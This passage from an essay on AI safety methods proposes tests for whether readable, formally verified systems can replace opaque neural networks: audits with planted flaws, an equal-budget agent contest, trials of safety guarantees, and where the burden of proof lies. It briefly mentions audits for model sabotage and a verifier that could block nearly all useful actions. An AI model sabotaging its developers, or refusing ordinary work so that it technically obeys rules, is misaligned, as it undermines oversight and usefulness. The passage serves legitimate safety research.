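A convincing audit would use flaws planted in many different ways, include models with no planted flaws, and give equally skilled teams the same amount of time, some with access to the models' internals and some without. An even better audit would use a naturally occurring flaw that the organisers had already confirmed by other means, though such cases are hard to collect.

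### A readable and an opaque system at equal cost

Auditing neural networks can't establish Premise 4, because the premise depends on whether something other than a network works. In a direct test, two teams would get the same documents and the same budget, say $50 million, to build an agent that runs purchasing for a simulated company for a year. One team could use any network it liked, and the other would have to build a system with a readable world model and aims. The organisers would choose the suppliers' behaviour and the emergencies only after both teams had finished.

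Judges would compare the agents' profits and worst losses. Outside engineers would then study each system for a month and predict its choices in 100 new situations. Without this step, a team could win by attaching sensible labels to a system nobody can predict.

Two systems that cost the same to train can differ in total cost. A team building a readable model may spend more on people who write and check it, while a team building an opaque network may spend more on interpreting it afterwards. A fair comparison has to include both expenses and the cost of running the systems. If the effort needed to explain a network grows faster than the network, a readable design could become cheaper for large systems even if it costs more for small ones.

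For the same reason, the trend matters more than any one result. OpenAI's weight-sparse networks had a computing penalty of at least a hundredfold. If that penalty fell to tenfold as budgets grew, critics would have a promising line of research. If it rose, Premise 4 would look much less plausible.

A win for the readable team would be very strong evidence, since hardly anyone who doubts Premise 4 would expect it. A loss would be weaker evidence, because developers have far more practice building networks. The comparisons so far have covered tables of data, small programs or a readable layer on top of an opaque network, so none closely resembles this test.

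### Carrying a guarantee from a simulation into real use

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI need to show that a proof about a model still protects people in the real world. Before a trial, engineers should publish the world model, the safety specification and every assumption behind the proof. An independent group should then record each time the system violates the specification and each time something happens that should be impossible under the model. The second record matters even if nobody gets hurt, because luck may have prevented the harm. For example, a valve that is leakproof in the model could leak in the trial without the tank overflowing.

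For 99% confidence in the water tank's guarantee over a year, the 3/n rule requires about 300 tank-years without a failure, such as 300 tanks running for one year each. If all the tanks have the same kind of valve, they may share a fault that appears only after two years, and a larger trial might not expose it. Engineers would need to vary the valves, weather and demand, and include some old equipment.

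The trial should also measure how many useful actions the verifier blocks, because an agent can obey every rule about purchases by buying nothing. If a system kept its guarantee for years in a real supply chain while approving most of the actions that experts thought sensible, critics could cite it as a working alternative for a fairly open-ended task. If the model needed constant exceptions, or the verifier blocked nearly everything, the result would be evidence against Premise 4 outside software and simple machines.

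### Who bears the burden of proof

None of these tests has yet given a decisive result, so people have to decide what to do in the meantime. Developers should arguably bear the burden of proof, because they choose when to release a system and profit from it, while people who never agreed to the risk may be harmed. Developers also have the weights, training data and staff to run the tests. Some already accept part of this burden. For example, Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic cites its audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company.

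Applied strictly, though, this standard would rule out almost any complicated system, because nobody can prove that such a system has no hidden flaws. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have lived if a hospital had adopted an accurate but opaque system sooner.

The opposite view is that critics should show that their alternative works, because they are asking other people to give up known benefits and spend billions on a design that might fail. Networks already do useful work, and no readable system matches them. But critics often can't inspect the systems they criticise, and a short record without disasters is poor evidence about agents that have only just become capable of causing them.

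Placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a particular step is more workable. A company that wants to let an agent spend money without approval should show that this is safe enough, and a critic who wants governments to require a different architecture should show that it can perform the required tasks.

The amount of evidence required should depend on how bad a mistake would be, as in Kaur's calculations. A regulator who considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should allow the release only if the chance that the agent is unsafe is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A firm limit on an agent's spending makes a wrongful release less harmful, so a company could reasonably use a capped agent on much weaker evidence than it would need for an uncapped one.
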